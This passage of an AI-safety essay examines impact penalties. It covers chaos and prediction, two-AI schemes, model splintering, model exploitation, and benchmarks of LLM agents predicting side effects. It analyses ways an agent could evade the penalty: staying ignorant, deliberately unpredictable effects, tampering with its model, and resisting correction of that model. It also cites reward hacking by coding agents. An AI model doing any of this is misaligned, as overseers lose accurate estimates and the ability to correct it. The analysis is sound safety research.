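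A toy model shows how much this depends on the agent's ignorance. One of the replies to *Does butterfly affect?* compares chaos to adding up a long list of numbers and checking whether the total is odd or even, since changing any one number by 1 flips the result. Let a hurricane form if an odd number of butterflies flap their wings, and let the agent control one butterfly among 1,001. If it predicts each of the others correctly with probability $1-p$, independently, then its own butterfly changes its estimated probability of a hurricane by

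$$(1-2p)^{1000}$$

At 99 percent accuracy this is about 2 in a billion, and at 99.999 percent it is 0.98. The action and the world are the same in both cases, but the better predictor gets almost the maximum penalty for an ordinary flap.

Refining the model should sometimes raise the penalty. For example, an agent that can tell that its fans will send a hurricane into a city ought to be penalized for running them. But Armstrong and Levinstein also describe an effect they don't want to count. An AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. They regard this as low impact because any number of minor events could have swung the result. The penalty would be low for an AI that couldn't foresee the vote, but an AI that could might be penalized for either breakfast because the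 choice would affect who governs.

Real weather will probably stay hard to predict for a long time. The University of Melbourne's *The butterfly effect* puts the limit of reliable forecasts at about a week. According to the research group AI Impacts, chaos theory can prove that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence that starts with a little uncertainty, though the statistics of the outcome may remain predictable. This suits a penalty on probabilities fairly well. It is less reassuring for elections, markets and individual people, because nobody has shown that a capable agent would hit a similar limit in predicting them.

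Armstrong and Levinstein also try a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's own foresight. The agent estimates how well an ideal predictor, looking back from perhaps 50 years later, could tell whether the AI had been on. But an ideal predictor could trace the hurricane, so nearly any action would be detectable. They therefore propose measuring how much randomly sampled data about the future the predictor would need before the evidence favoured one answer by more than ten to one. The more the AI changed the world, the less data the predictor would need, so a designer would have to reverse this quantity before using it as a penalty. Estimating it requires the agent to model a predictor much better than itself.

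### Keep the agent's forecasts vague, or only its penalty?

Lindner and colleagues reject limiting what an agent can predict, even if ignorance helps, because an agent has to foresee harm to avoid it. They would rather have a better penalty for agents that predict well.

They also doubt that coarser features solve the problem. An online shop can forecast demand from broad totals without modelling each customer, but the weather is as chaotic in broad variables as in fine ones, and a small disturbance eventually affects whether it rains. A capable system might also change its features to predict better, and its designers would then lose control over how coarse those features are.

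That last objection is strongest when the agent uses the same features to make predictions and to measure impact, but it could use different ones. The agent could forecast in any amount of detail and convert the result into the designers' broad variables only when it calculates the penalty. It would still foresee that an open valve will flood the basement. This doesn't help with the butterflies, because that problem arose when the forecast of a broad variable became too good.

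Lindner and colleagues propose comparing $p(s_t \mid A)$, the probability of each state given the agent's actions $A$, with $p(s_t \mid B)$, its probability given the baseline actions $B$. The agent computes both by averaging over every disturbance it didn't cause. The designer can fix the range of these disturbances, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's probabilities depend on what the agent happens not to know. If the designer makes the agent treat every other butterfly as 1 percent uncertain, its own flap counts for 2 in a billion, however well it can actually predict the others.

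The drawback is that the penalty ignores what the agent actually knows. An agent that knows what all the other butterflies will do could use one flap to aim a hurricane and still get a penalty of almost zero, which a scheming agent could exploit. The designer also has to decide what counts as outside. A gust of wind clearly does, but a person's reaction to something the agent said is partly the agent's doing.

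Weather forecasters already do something close to this averaging. In ensemble forecasting, as the University of Melbourne describes it, meteorologists run many simulations from slightly different starting conditions to estimate how likely each outcome is. An agent could run one set of simulations with its action and another without it. With 100 runs in each set, the two estimates for any one of the ten coasts would typically differ by about 0.04 through chance alone, and the largest of the ten differences would be nearer 0.08. Making these errors ten times smaller would take 10,000 runs in each set, and the model could still be wrong in ways that no number of runs would reveal.

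### Penalties computed under a false assumption

A working penalty of this kind can block an outcome people want. If an asteroid is heading for Earth and someone asks a low-impact AI to aim a laser at it, the AI will refuse, because saving the planet would be an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by using two AIs, each of which plans as if the other were switched off, though the designers know that both are almost certainly on.

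Alice works out the laser's $x$-coordinate and Bob its $y$-coordinate. The laser hits the asteroid only if both are right. Alice aims to get her coordinate right and keep her impact low, but both aims apply only to worlds where Bob is switched off. Bob's aims are the same for his own coordinate and impact, and apply only to worlds where Alice is switched off.

| | Bob off | Bob on |
|---|---|---|
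| Alice off | Asteroid hits Earth | Asteroid hits Earth |
| Alice on | Asteroid hits Earth | Laser deflects asteroid |

Let $Y$ be the event that Bob is on. With the earlier formula, Alice's penalty is

$$R_{\text{Alice}} = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X, \neg Y) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, \neg Y)\big|$$

This compares the two outcomes in the "Bob off" column. Without Bob's coordinate the laser misses, so the asteroid hits Earth either way and Alice's penalty is about zero. She therefore outputs the correct number. Bob does the same for the same reason, and together they deflect the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape and take over the world, she would have a large impact in the "Bob off" worlds too, so the penalty would discourage it.

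The protection doesn't cover harm that needs both of them. If the laser destroyed a city instead of deflecting the asteroid in the table, both penalties would still be zero. Whether the laser hits the asteroid or the city depends on whether the designers defined the two coordinates correctly. Impact penalties are supposed to help when the designers get the task wrong, but this one doesn't help with joint effects.

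Alice's world model also has to be accurate about a world without Bob, a situation that almost never occurs. If the designers always switch both AIs on, she has no experience of that situation, and her penalty depends entirely on how her model generalizes to it.

Armstrong and Levinstein say the scheme fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can meet. Alice must assume Bob is off even when she sees him moving, so she has to find a complicated explanation for what she sees. Her behaviour becomes undefined and probably stops being low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having Alice learn general rules for low impact while assuming Bob is off, then follow those rules everywhere. But the rule "if Bob is off, do nothing; if Bob is on, start a nuclear war" is also low impact whenever Bob is off. This rule looks artificial, but they found no easy way to rule out all such rules.

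The same false assumption can make a penalty stricter. In *low impact*, two AIs normally share a task, and each is ready to take over all of it if the other fails. Each calculates that it has almost no impact, however large their joint effect, because the other would do the work anyway. If each has to assume that the other is off, the work would not get done without it, so it counts the effects of that work as its own impact.

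In a less extreme arrangement, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random draw picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the designers announce it. The AI computes its penalty only over worlds with that announcement, which a random pick would bring about one time in a thousand. It can raise the chance of success without a penalty, as long as a world in which its advice worked looks like one in which the random draw happened to pick the best stock. The designers must not reward the AI for the announcement, since it could bring one about in much worse ways than by picking a good stock.

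### When the model gains new concepts

All of these penalties refer to things in the agent's model, and an agent that keeps learning may stop describing the world in those terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent replaces its model and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic and may not appear at all, it no longer has a rule for judging temperature.

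According to *low impact*, refining the model could reduce a penalty on the movement of atoms to zero if the agent concludes that there are no atoms, only quarks. It could also raise a penalty on the number of things an action affects to its maximum. Early in training, an agent may have a small causal model in which each action affects a few things, so it seems to minimize its impact. Once it learns that every action affects everything, the penalty is the same for every action. Tests on the early version wouldn't reveal this problem, which might appear after the agent has become too capable for anyone to shut down.

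Naiff and Goel call this shift in what counts as low impact "model splintering", Armstrong's term for what happens when refining a model splits one concept into several that no longer coincide. They note that people experience it too. For example, someone who loses their faith may stop seeing private blasphemy as a serious act.

The robot and the vase can show how a penalty splinters. The robot's old model has one variable for the vase, whole or broken, and its penalty is 1 for breaking it. The refined model has two variables, whether the vase is in one piece and whether it holds water. Every vase the robot has met was either in one piece and watertight or in pieces and useless. So for any α between 0 and 1, the penalty

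$$\alpha\,[\text{in pieces}] + (1-\alpha)\,[\text{leaks}]$$

matches the old one on everything in its experience, where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if not.

Now the robot meets a vase that would crack if the robot took the straight route. A cracked vase is in one piece but leaks, so its penalty is 1 − α. The straight route earns a reward of 10, and the detour earns 9 with no penalty. With λ = 5, the robot takes the detour only if α is below 0.8. Nothing in the robot's past experience determines α, so the old penalty doesn't settle which route it should take, even though the refined model predicts the crack perfectly.

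Most new knowledge doesn't cause this problem. If the robot learns that whole vases ring when tapped, and every whole vase it will ever meet does ring, the extra variable changes nothing. The penalty becomes ambiguous only when features that used to occur together no longer do. The robot can check for this by looking for interpretations of the penalty that agree on old cases but disagree on the new one. It could then ask someone, or use the highest penalty that any interpretation gives. Using the highest penalty protects the cracked vase, but a very detailed model allows so many interpretations that almost any action would be high impact under one of them, and the robot would go back to doing nothing.

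### Translating the old penalty

De Blanc would instead translate the goal automatically. He looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. If $U$ was defined on the old states, the agent applies φ and then evaluates $U$. The same procedure would work for a penalty.

To find φ, he also defines a map in the other direction and measures how well each model matches the other. The agent translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same starting from the old model, and also compares what the two models predict its sensors will show. The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch.

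De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. It can only tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. In the best of ten searches, φ matched each end with the same end, which left the goal intact. It matched the new second and fourth positions with the old second and third, and split the new middle position almost evenly between those two old ones. A penalty of 1 for standing in the old second position would become 0.503 in the new middle one, which seems a fair compromise.

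De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. His searches also got stuck in several different local solutions. Impact penalties have a further problem because φ depends only on how the two models behave, not on what anyone values. If a cracked vase looks the same to the robot's camera as a whole one and responds the same way to being pushed, φ will probably map it to a whole vase, and the penalty for the crack disappears. De Blanc mentions that defining the goal on the agent's sensor readings would avoid translation, since the readings keep their meaning when the model changes. He rejects this because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

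Another approach is to choose concepts that will survive refinement. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept is sure to translate between models. In the exact case, with two sets of observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, the agent must be able to work out the concept from either set alone, and once it knows the concept, it must learn nothing more about one set from the other. Two photographs of a vase from opposite sides would meet these conditions if each showed whether the vase was whole and everything else in them was unrelated. A crack visible from only one side would violate the first condition. The paper acknowledges that such concepts don't always exist, and that the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately.

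A designer could use the conditions to decide which variables to trust in a penalty. But whether a concept meets them depends on the model's predictions, which change as the model is refined, so a concept that meets them today may fail once the model includes cracked vases. The conditions also don't identify the concepts people care about, since the Earth's orbit probably meets them more easily than a person's privacy does.

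Naiff and Goel suggest training the world model first and then training a separate classifier on people's ratings of which outcomes are high impact. If the world model doesn't change during the second stage, the concept of impact can't splinter while the classifier is learning it. They warn that the agent may still learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The method also works only while the world model stays frozen, because an agent that keeps learning needs new ratings whenever its concepts change. But an agent that stops learning will keep misjudging any effect it didn't understand when training ended.

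## How an agent can lower the penalty without lowering its impact

An impact penalty rewards an agent for having a low estimated impact. When the estimate comes from a learned model, the agent can score well either by being careful or by benefiting from the model's errors, which it can do without building a helper robot. The easiest way to benefit from the errors is to search through many plans, which requires no intention to exploit them. Staying ignorant of consequences requires more foresight, and altering the model requires the most.

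### Picking the plan with the luckiest error

Suppose an agent has 100 plans that earn the same task reward and do the same amount of harm. Its estimates of their penalties have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 100 such errors averages about −2.5σ, so the agent underestimates the penalty of its chosen plan by about 2.5σ on average.

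| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

This can lead an agent to act when it should do nothing. Suppose each plan has a task reward of 4 and a true penalty of 1, with λ = 5 and σ = 0.2. Each plan's true score is then −1, while doing nothing scores 0. An agent that considers only one plan wrongly prefers it to doing nothing 16 percent of the time. With ten plans, the agent wrongly prefers at least one of them 82 percent of the time, and with 100 it is practically certain to do so. The error becomes more likely because the agent searches more plans, even though its model is equally accurate in all three cases.

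Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated penalty can also favour more harmful plans. Suppose 50 familiar plans each have a true penalty of 0.8 and typical estimation errors of 0.05, while 50 unfamiliar plans each have a true penalty of 1 and typical errors of 0.2. The lowest estimate averages 0.69 for the familiar plans and 0.55 for the unfamiliar ones. The agent therefore picks an unfamiliar plan about 95 percent of the time, even though all the unfamiliar plans do more harm.

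The effect is smaller if the plans' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the underestimate for 100 plans falls from 2.5σ to about 1.25σ. A penalty like AUP's also can't go below zero, so the agent can't underestimate it by more than its full size. If the plans differ in harm, selection also tends to favor less harmful ones. When the true penalties vary as much as the errors do, about half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real.

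### Exploitation of learned models

Researchers have observed this kind of selection in agents that train inside a learned model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes model exploitation, in which an agent finds transitions the model gets wrong and uses them to reach a high predicted return, for example by teleporting through the walls of a maze. Such exploitation is concentrated where the model has had little data, which is also where destructive actions tend to be.

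The best-known case comes from *World Models*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained agents inside a learned model of a level of the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs and scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. Some agents found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With very little randomness in the model's predictions, agents scored 2,086 in the model and 193 in the real game, where random play scored 210. Part of that gap arose because this version of the model omitted the monsters' attacks entirely, whatever the agent did, so it wasn't all exploitation. With more randomness the monsters did fire, and the best agents scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

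In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) penalized an agent for dying while training it inside a learned model of a battle game, in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's towers, then tested it in the real game. Two training runs repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 test games and fell to between zero and eight within a few updates. Nothing Kieto measured inside the model tracked the collapse. The correlation with real wins was 0.23 for reward in the model and 0.16 for deaths in the model, but 0.82 for deaths in the real game. The agent was learning to stop fighting. Kieto blames this on the penalty combined with a model that gave too much reward for safe activity. Removing the penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates but didn't prevent it.

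The heroes actually died less often during the collapse, so this agent had not found a way to cause harm without being penalized. It had become too cautious to be useful, but this was not visible in any number computed in the model.

A later version of Kieto's model comes closer to a case of hidden harm. On the agent's own games, it predicted only 42 percent as many hero deaths as occurred, so a death penalty computed from it would have been less than half its proper size. The agent took too many risks in the real game and died 3.3 times for every kill. Kieto suggests that the agent learned to take these risks from the model, but calls the link an inference that still needs an experiment. An earlier agent that had trained with a death penalty died almost as often, 29.1 times a game compared with 30.7, so the later agent's training without one probably doesn't explain the risks.

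Robot models have a similar bias. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that recorded demonstrations mostly show successes, so a model trained on them can overestimate success when a robot makes mistakes. For example, it may show an object rising with the gripper after the gripper has missed it. Two such models systematically overestimated how often robots would succeed, especially less capable robots. A model trained on recordings with few breakages would probably underestimate breakage for the same reason, though Liu and colleagues didn't measure that. Training in a biased model can still help. Across four real tasks, training in the uncorrected model raised a robot's success rate by 8 percentage points, and training in a corrected one raised it by 20.

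Exploitation isn't always noticeable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns on a simulated task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright, and finds only small differences over three training runs. The paper suggests the differences were small because the agent looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. An agent that has to catch delayed side effects needs to look further ahead.

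### How far can a model misrank two policies?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitable errors are nearly unavoidable. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and agents that can vary their action probabilities continuously. In this setting, a model ranks at least two policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof doesn't establish that an agent will find these two policies or that the ranking error is large.

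To deal with size, the paper derives a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. There are no two policies such that reality favours one by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε, as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

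With γ = 0.97 and a model that is 99 percent right, this guarantee rules out only reversals larger than ε = 8.1, on a scale where the highest possible value is 33.3. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 at the same discount would take a model that is about 99.9 percent right. The theorem also assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the model, which isn't true of an impact penalty computed from the model. The model can therefore misrank plans by getting the penalty wrong as well as by mispredicting the outcome.

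### When it pays not to look

Besides exploiting its model's existing errors through selection, an agent may have a reason to keep them. In the example of the hurricane and the ten coasts, an agent that cools a data centre normally gets no penalty, because it can't foresee which coast its fans will send the storm to. Suppose cooling earns 5, λ is 10, and the agent could first study the weather well enough to predict the storm with and without the fans. Nine times in ten, it would find that the fans move the hurricane from one coast to another. Running them would then score 5 − 10 = −5, so it would do nothing. It could cool the building without a penalty only in the remaining tenth of cases. The agent would therefore average 0.5 if it studied the weather and 5 if it didn't, so it would give up as much as 4.5 in reward to stay ignorant.

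Free information can leave an agent with this kind of penalty worse off, because the penalty depends on what the agent knows. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent could always ignore the information and do no worse than it would have without it.

But staying ignorant doesn't always raise the agent's score. Suppose opening a door has a 50 percent chance of breaking a vase behind it, and the vase is safe if the door stays shut. If the agent opens the door without looking, it gets half the full penalty and scores 5 − 5 = 0. If it looks first, it opens the door only when the vase is out of the way and scores 2.5 on average. A penalty on probabilities thus encourages the agent to investigate when its action could cause harm but not prevent it, and discourages investigation when the action might either cause or prevent an outcome. If the designer counts only effects the agent considers likely, the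 agent no longer has a reason to look. With a cut-off of 60 percent, the possible breakage isn't penalized, so the agent opens the door without looking and scores 5.

If looking around tends to be followed by higher penalties, ordinary training will make the agent look around less, even if the agent never reasons about the connection. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this happens.

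### Butterfly effects on purpose

An impact penalty could ignore effects that are hard to predict, just as people seldom blame each other for butterfly effects. For example, taking a different route to work may eventually change which children are born, but nobody can predict how. Critics argue that an AI system, unlike a person, might be able to cause butterfly effects deliberately, and would then have a reason to channel its impact through them to avoid the penalty.

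This argument works if the agent plans with a better forecast than the one its penalty uses, as it could under Lindner and colleagues' proposal. If both use the same forecast, the agent can't aim a hurricane without a penalty, because it has to foresee an effect to aim it, and the penalty counts the effects it foresees.

The agent can still prefer methods whose effects it can't predict. Suppose a trading agent can raise money by selling shares, which lowers their price by 1 percent, or by starting a rumour that moves the price 20 percent up or down with equal probability. If the penalty is the change in the expected price, only the sale adds to it. AUP has the same gap because its Q-values are averages over possible outcomes. If an action turns an auxiliary value of 10 into either 20 or 0 with equal probability, the average stays at 10 and the penalty is zero. With the stepwise inaction baseline,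 the agent isn't penalized for the change later either, because each new comparison starts from the agent's current state.

Averaging the size of the change over all outcomes would close this gap, but random events unrelated to the agent would then add to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty would count the rumour if the share price were one of its variables, because it compares the probabilities of different prices and the rumour spreads the probability over a wider range of prices.

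*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that proposed AUP, opens by requiring an impact measure for an advanced agent to cover so much that no clever strategy can produce a kind of change that escapes it. A rule that exempts unpredictable effects can't meet this standard, because the agent can avoid the penalty by producing unpredictable effects.

### Tampering with what the model sees

Naiff and Goel compare the incentive for model tampering to the incentive for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever computes its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues worked out when an incentive for reward tampering exists, and most of their analysis also applies to impact penalties.

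In one example, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with pictures and then walking to the goal area. Similarly, a robot whose penalty depends only on its latest camera image could lower the penalty for breaking a vase by holding up a picture of an intact one.

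One remedy they analyse, from the researcher Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent believes instead of what it sees. An agent that has stuck pictures on its lens can remember doing so, and an accurate model will not predict real diamonds behind them. An impact penalty computed from a world model is already based on beliefs. If the model takes the robot's whole history into account, it still predicts a broken vase after the robot drives straight at it with the camera turned away, so the robot would have to change the model itself to lower the penalty.

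### Which model judges the plan?

Whether the robot gains by changing its model depends on which model computes the penalty for its later actions. In the earlier example, the robot earns 10 by going straight and breaking the vase, or 9 by going around, with λ = 5. Suppose it can first edit its model to predict no effects on vases. The edit takes time, which reduces the reward by 0.5, but has no penalty of its own. It lowers the estimated AUP penalty for the straight route from 0.547 to 0.050, the same as for the detour.

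| Plan | Score with the present model | Score with the model the robot will have |
|---|---|---|
| Go around | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Go straight | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Edit the model, then go straight | 6.77 | 9.25 |

If the robot uses its present model to compute the penalty for the whole plan, editing is pointless, because that model still predicts that the vase will break. If it uses the model it will have at the time, editing is the best plan as long as it lowers the robot's score by less than 1, the task reward the robot gives up by going around. The incentive to tamper is therefore strongest where the penalty restricts the agent most.

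Both arrangements are realistic. A planner can simulate the future and score it with its current model. When an agent is instead trained on the penalties it receives, the system computes each penalty with whatever model exists at that moment. If such an agent happens to find a way to corrupt the model during training, the low penalties that follow will reinforce that behavior. In Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments, the agent couldn't do this because the researchers had frozen the network that computed the penalty.

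Everitt and colleagues show that using the present model can give an agent a reason to protect that model, if the agent takes into account that its later self will act on a different one. Suppose the robot's model wrongly gives the vase only a 10 percent chance of breaking, and engineers want to correct it. Under the faulty model, going straight scores 9.50 and going around scores 8.75. The robot would go around after the correction, so it would give up as much as 0.75 in reward to avoid being corrected.

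Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that chooses each action as if its present model would guide all its later actions. This agent has no reason to tamper with the model or to protect it. It also has no reason to avoid studying the weather, because it plans as if it would run the fans whatever the forecast. An agent that expects its later self to refuse to run the fans would still prefer not to study the weather.

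These results require the model to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An impact estimate often won't be private. For example, if engineers read it before approving a plan, a false estimate can get the plan approved, and an agent can foresee that benefit using its current model. Everitt and colleagues also require the function that turns beliefs into rewards to stay fixed and to interpret those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may gain by moving into belief states that the function misinterprets.

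### Is the incentive stronger than for reward tampering?

Naiff and Goel think tampering with the model helps an agent achieve goals in the real world, while tampering with the reward only produces a better signal. Their argument depends on whether the penalty is part of the agent's goal. In the table above, the penalty is part of the goal, so an agent that judges plans by its present model gains nothing by tampering with that model.

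Now suppose the robot cares only about delivering the box, and a separate filter blocks any plan with an estimated penalty above 0.3. This filter blocks the straight route, and the detour earns 9. If the robot edits the model the filter uses and then goes straight, it earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, which is more than the detour earns, even though it knows the vase will break. The robot has no reason to tamper with its reward signal, because a false signal doesn't deliver the box. So Naiff and Goel's claim is right for penalties that act as an outside constraint, but doubtful for penalties that the agent includes in its own evaluation of a plan.

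One objection is that a false model also makes an agent worse at its task. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about observations. An agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate when its reward function shares them, because the agent needs the information, but that reason disappears when the two use separate observations.

The edit gains the robot 1 per delivery, minus a one-time loss for making it. But a model that doesn't predict broken vases won't predict puddles either. If the robot slips on one delivery in ten and loses the whole reward of 10 each time, it loses an average of 1 per delivery, which cancels the gain.

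This reply works for crude tampering, but a careful agent could leave the puddles in its model and change only the variable used to compute the penalty. The reply is also weakest for the effects that penalties are mainly meant to prevent, because an agent can be completely wrong about things its task doesn't depend on and still do the task just as well. If the penalty used a separate model, the agent would have no interest in keeping that model accurate, but designers could lock it more easily than one the agent has to keep updating.

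### Evidence of tampering

Nobody seems to have shown an agent altering its own world model to lower an impact penalty. Naiff and Goel offer an argument but no experiment, and they assume the agent doesn't tamper when they discuss particular impact measures. Everitt and colleagues' results are also theoretical. They wrote that the reinforcement learning agents of the time mostly weren't capable of serious tampering.

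Agents now interfere with evaluation in simpler ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes language-model agents that write the expected test results into their code instead of solving the problem. Others call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then answer from what they already knew. The survey classifies some of this behaviour as optimizing the verifier itself. The behaviour shows that agents trained on a measurement learn to satisfy it, including in ways its designers didn't intend. But the verifiers were programs outside the agent, and an agent can game one without understanding or changing its own beliefs.

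In a milder form of tampering, an agent would influence what its model learns through its choice of experiences, without editing the model. Kieto's system made this possible because it kept retraining the model on games the agent had played, but the model became more accurate. On the final agent's games, a version from before this retraining predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there really were, an error in the agent's favour, while the retrained version predicted 1.16 times as many. The data came from the real game, where the agent couldn't control what the recordings showed. The retrained model still missed nearly all of the stuns that heroes inflicted on each other.

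## How well current AI agents predict the effects of their actions

Experiments with impact penalties have used small networks, each trained on one game or grid. Most AI agents in use today are language models that act by calling tools, which are programs that search records, edit files or send messages. If such an agent had to penalize its own impact, the penalty would depend on how well the agent predicts what a tool call will change. Recent studies have measured how well agents make these predictions, but they don't compute a penalty from them. They also don't test how well agents predict what would have happened if they had done nothing, which the penalty would compare with the effects of the action.

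### Side effects in a company's database

Business software is a good test of prediction because one small change can set off many others. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ServiceNow, a platform on which companies manage equipment, accounts and support requests, with more than 4,000 automatic rules. In one example, an agent assigns a device to a user who already has three. One rule lowers the security clearance of anyone with more than three devices, and another then takes away any device that needs the old clearance. The agent sees only a message that its change succeeded.

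Gupta and colleagues gave language models up to five tool calls and asked them to predict every resulting change, including the table, the field, and the old and new values. They scored each answer by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of distinct changes that were predicted or happened. For example, if ten changes happened and a model predicted ten but got only five right, it would score 5/15, or 33 percent. GPT-5.1 averaged 18 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22 percent. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet predicted far too few changes, so a penalty based on the number of predicted changes would have been too small. Gemini predicted about the right number, so its penalty might have been about the right size even though most of its predictions were wrong.

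The models also carried out tasks of about 13 steps under a constraint, such as never giving a user more than three open incidents. When Sonnet saw only the tools' replies, it completed 32 percent of the tasks, but only 4 percent without breaking a constraint. When it also saw a log of every change after each step, these figures rose to 58 and 30 percent. Even with the log, Sonnet broke a constraint in nearly half of the tasks it completed.

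In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) separated direct effects from side effects on the same platform. A direct effect follows from the action and the definition of the table it changes, while a side effect happens because a rule carries the change into another table. They invented the tables and rules so that models couldn't rely on memory. The scores below use the same formula, but models only have to identify the right field, not its new value.

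| | Direct effects | Side effects in other tables |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the rules | 0.56–0.60 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Model that looks up the rules | 0.63–0.66 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Model with the rules in its prompt | 0.63–0.68 | 0.64–0.70 |

The 37 test cases contained 424 side effects triggered by rules and 177 direct effects. A penalty computed with a model that lacks the rules would miss most of the impact, so it would barely distinguish an action that triggers a long chain of rules from one that triggers none.

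The cause is mainly missing information, because nobody can deduce a company's private rules from general knowledge. An agent that looked them up before predicting did almost as well as one that had them in its prompt. This only works where someone has written the rules down and the agent has permission to read them. Training on records from other systems was a poor substitute. It raised one model's score to 92 percent on systems like those it had trained on, but the same model scored only about 41 percent on the invented ones, even with the rules in its prompt. (These two scores also required the right values.)

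Nair and colleagues examined two cases by hand and found that the model made large errors even though it had every relevant rule. In one, changing a single field on an invoice led to 44 recorded changes. The model predicted 22, of which 15 were right. In the other, there were 48 changes, and the model predicted 26, of which 14 were right. A penalty that counted the predicted changes would have been about half its proper size in both cases. Doubling λ wouldn't fix this, because it would also double the penalty for actions that set off no chain of changes.

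The model found at least three quarters of the effects of the first two rules in each chain, but about a tenth or less of the later ones. It also tended to assume that a rule would change one record when the rule changed every matching record. That mistake is dangerous for an impact penalty because a small edit and a disaster may differ only in how many records they affect. Two cases are too few to establish how common these mistakes are, and newer models may make fewer of them.

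### Lost options and actions that can't be undone

AUP penalizes an action for changing what the agent can do later. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models notice that an action will remove an option they need. The agent plays 60 short stories in which it can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance needs a golden dragon head that has probably been left behind in a hall. The agent can go back and load the head onto the van, unless it has already looked at a photo of the head still on its stand. Looking at the photo first lowers its chance of success from 100 to 30 percent.

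Claude Haiku 5.5 read the harmful record in 28 percent of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 39 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 percent and DeepSeek Flash in only 4 percent. Zhang then put the same note under every record, harmless or not, warning that reading the record could make some changes impossible. The rates for the first three models fell to 3, 6 and 1 percent. The note didn't identify the dangerous record, so these models must have been able to work out which one it was, but usually hadn't done so without the note.

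This is mildly encouraging for impact penalties, because computing one would make the agent check, before every action, what it is about to lose. But Zhang's prompt stated the rule about reading, whereas an agent in a real system might have to discover such a rule itself. The older GPT-4o-mini made the mistake in 72 percent of episodes, and none of the reminders helped it.

It can also be hard to determine whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. Their draft ratings disagreed with the tools' own annotations for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. In their experiments with files, databases and web browsers, whether a user could recover from a change depended on whether anything had saved the earlier state and on what had happened since, so a fixed label can be wrong.

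A tool's effect on its own data can also be a misleading guide to whether an action can be undone. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out that sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but the sender can't take it back once people have read it. They trained small language models to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions like this. The training carried over only partly to tools the models hadn't seen before.

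### Predictions over many steps

Errors compound in language models as they do in other learned models. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, scores fell from 22–32 percent for one tool call to 13–15 percent for five. Nair and colleagues repeated this test with Claude Opus 4.6, whose score fell from 40 to 11 percent. Letting the model look up rules and records at every step roughly doubled its final score, but the score still fell from 45 to 20 percent.

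In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) studied how accurately an agent tracks the current state of the world as a task goes on. Their agent keeps a written description of the world and updates it after each action, and a simulator compares this description with the true state. In one task, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had five of these to track and never did when it had 20 or more.

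Song and Cai then looked at failed runs near the point where success dropped sharply. Across three tasks and two models, the description became badly wrong before the agent's first invalid action in 71 to 78 percent of these runs, typically two steps before. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. So an agent may compute its penalty from a wrong description for a couple of steps while its actions still look normal. The period is probably longer, because Song and Cai counted a description as wrong only once its average agreement with the truth had fallen below half. Both models are small and old, and stronger models should keep track of more before they fail.

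### What a competent agent has to know

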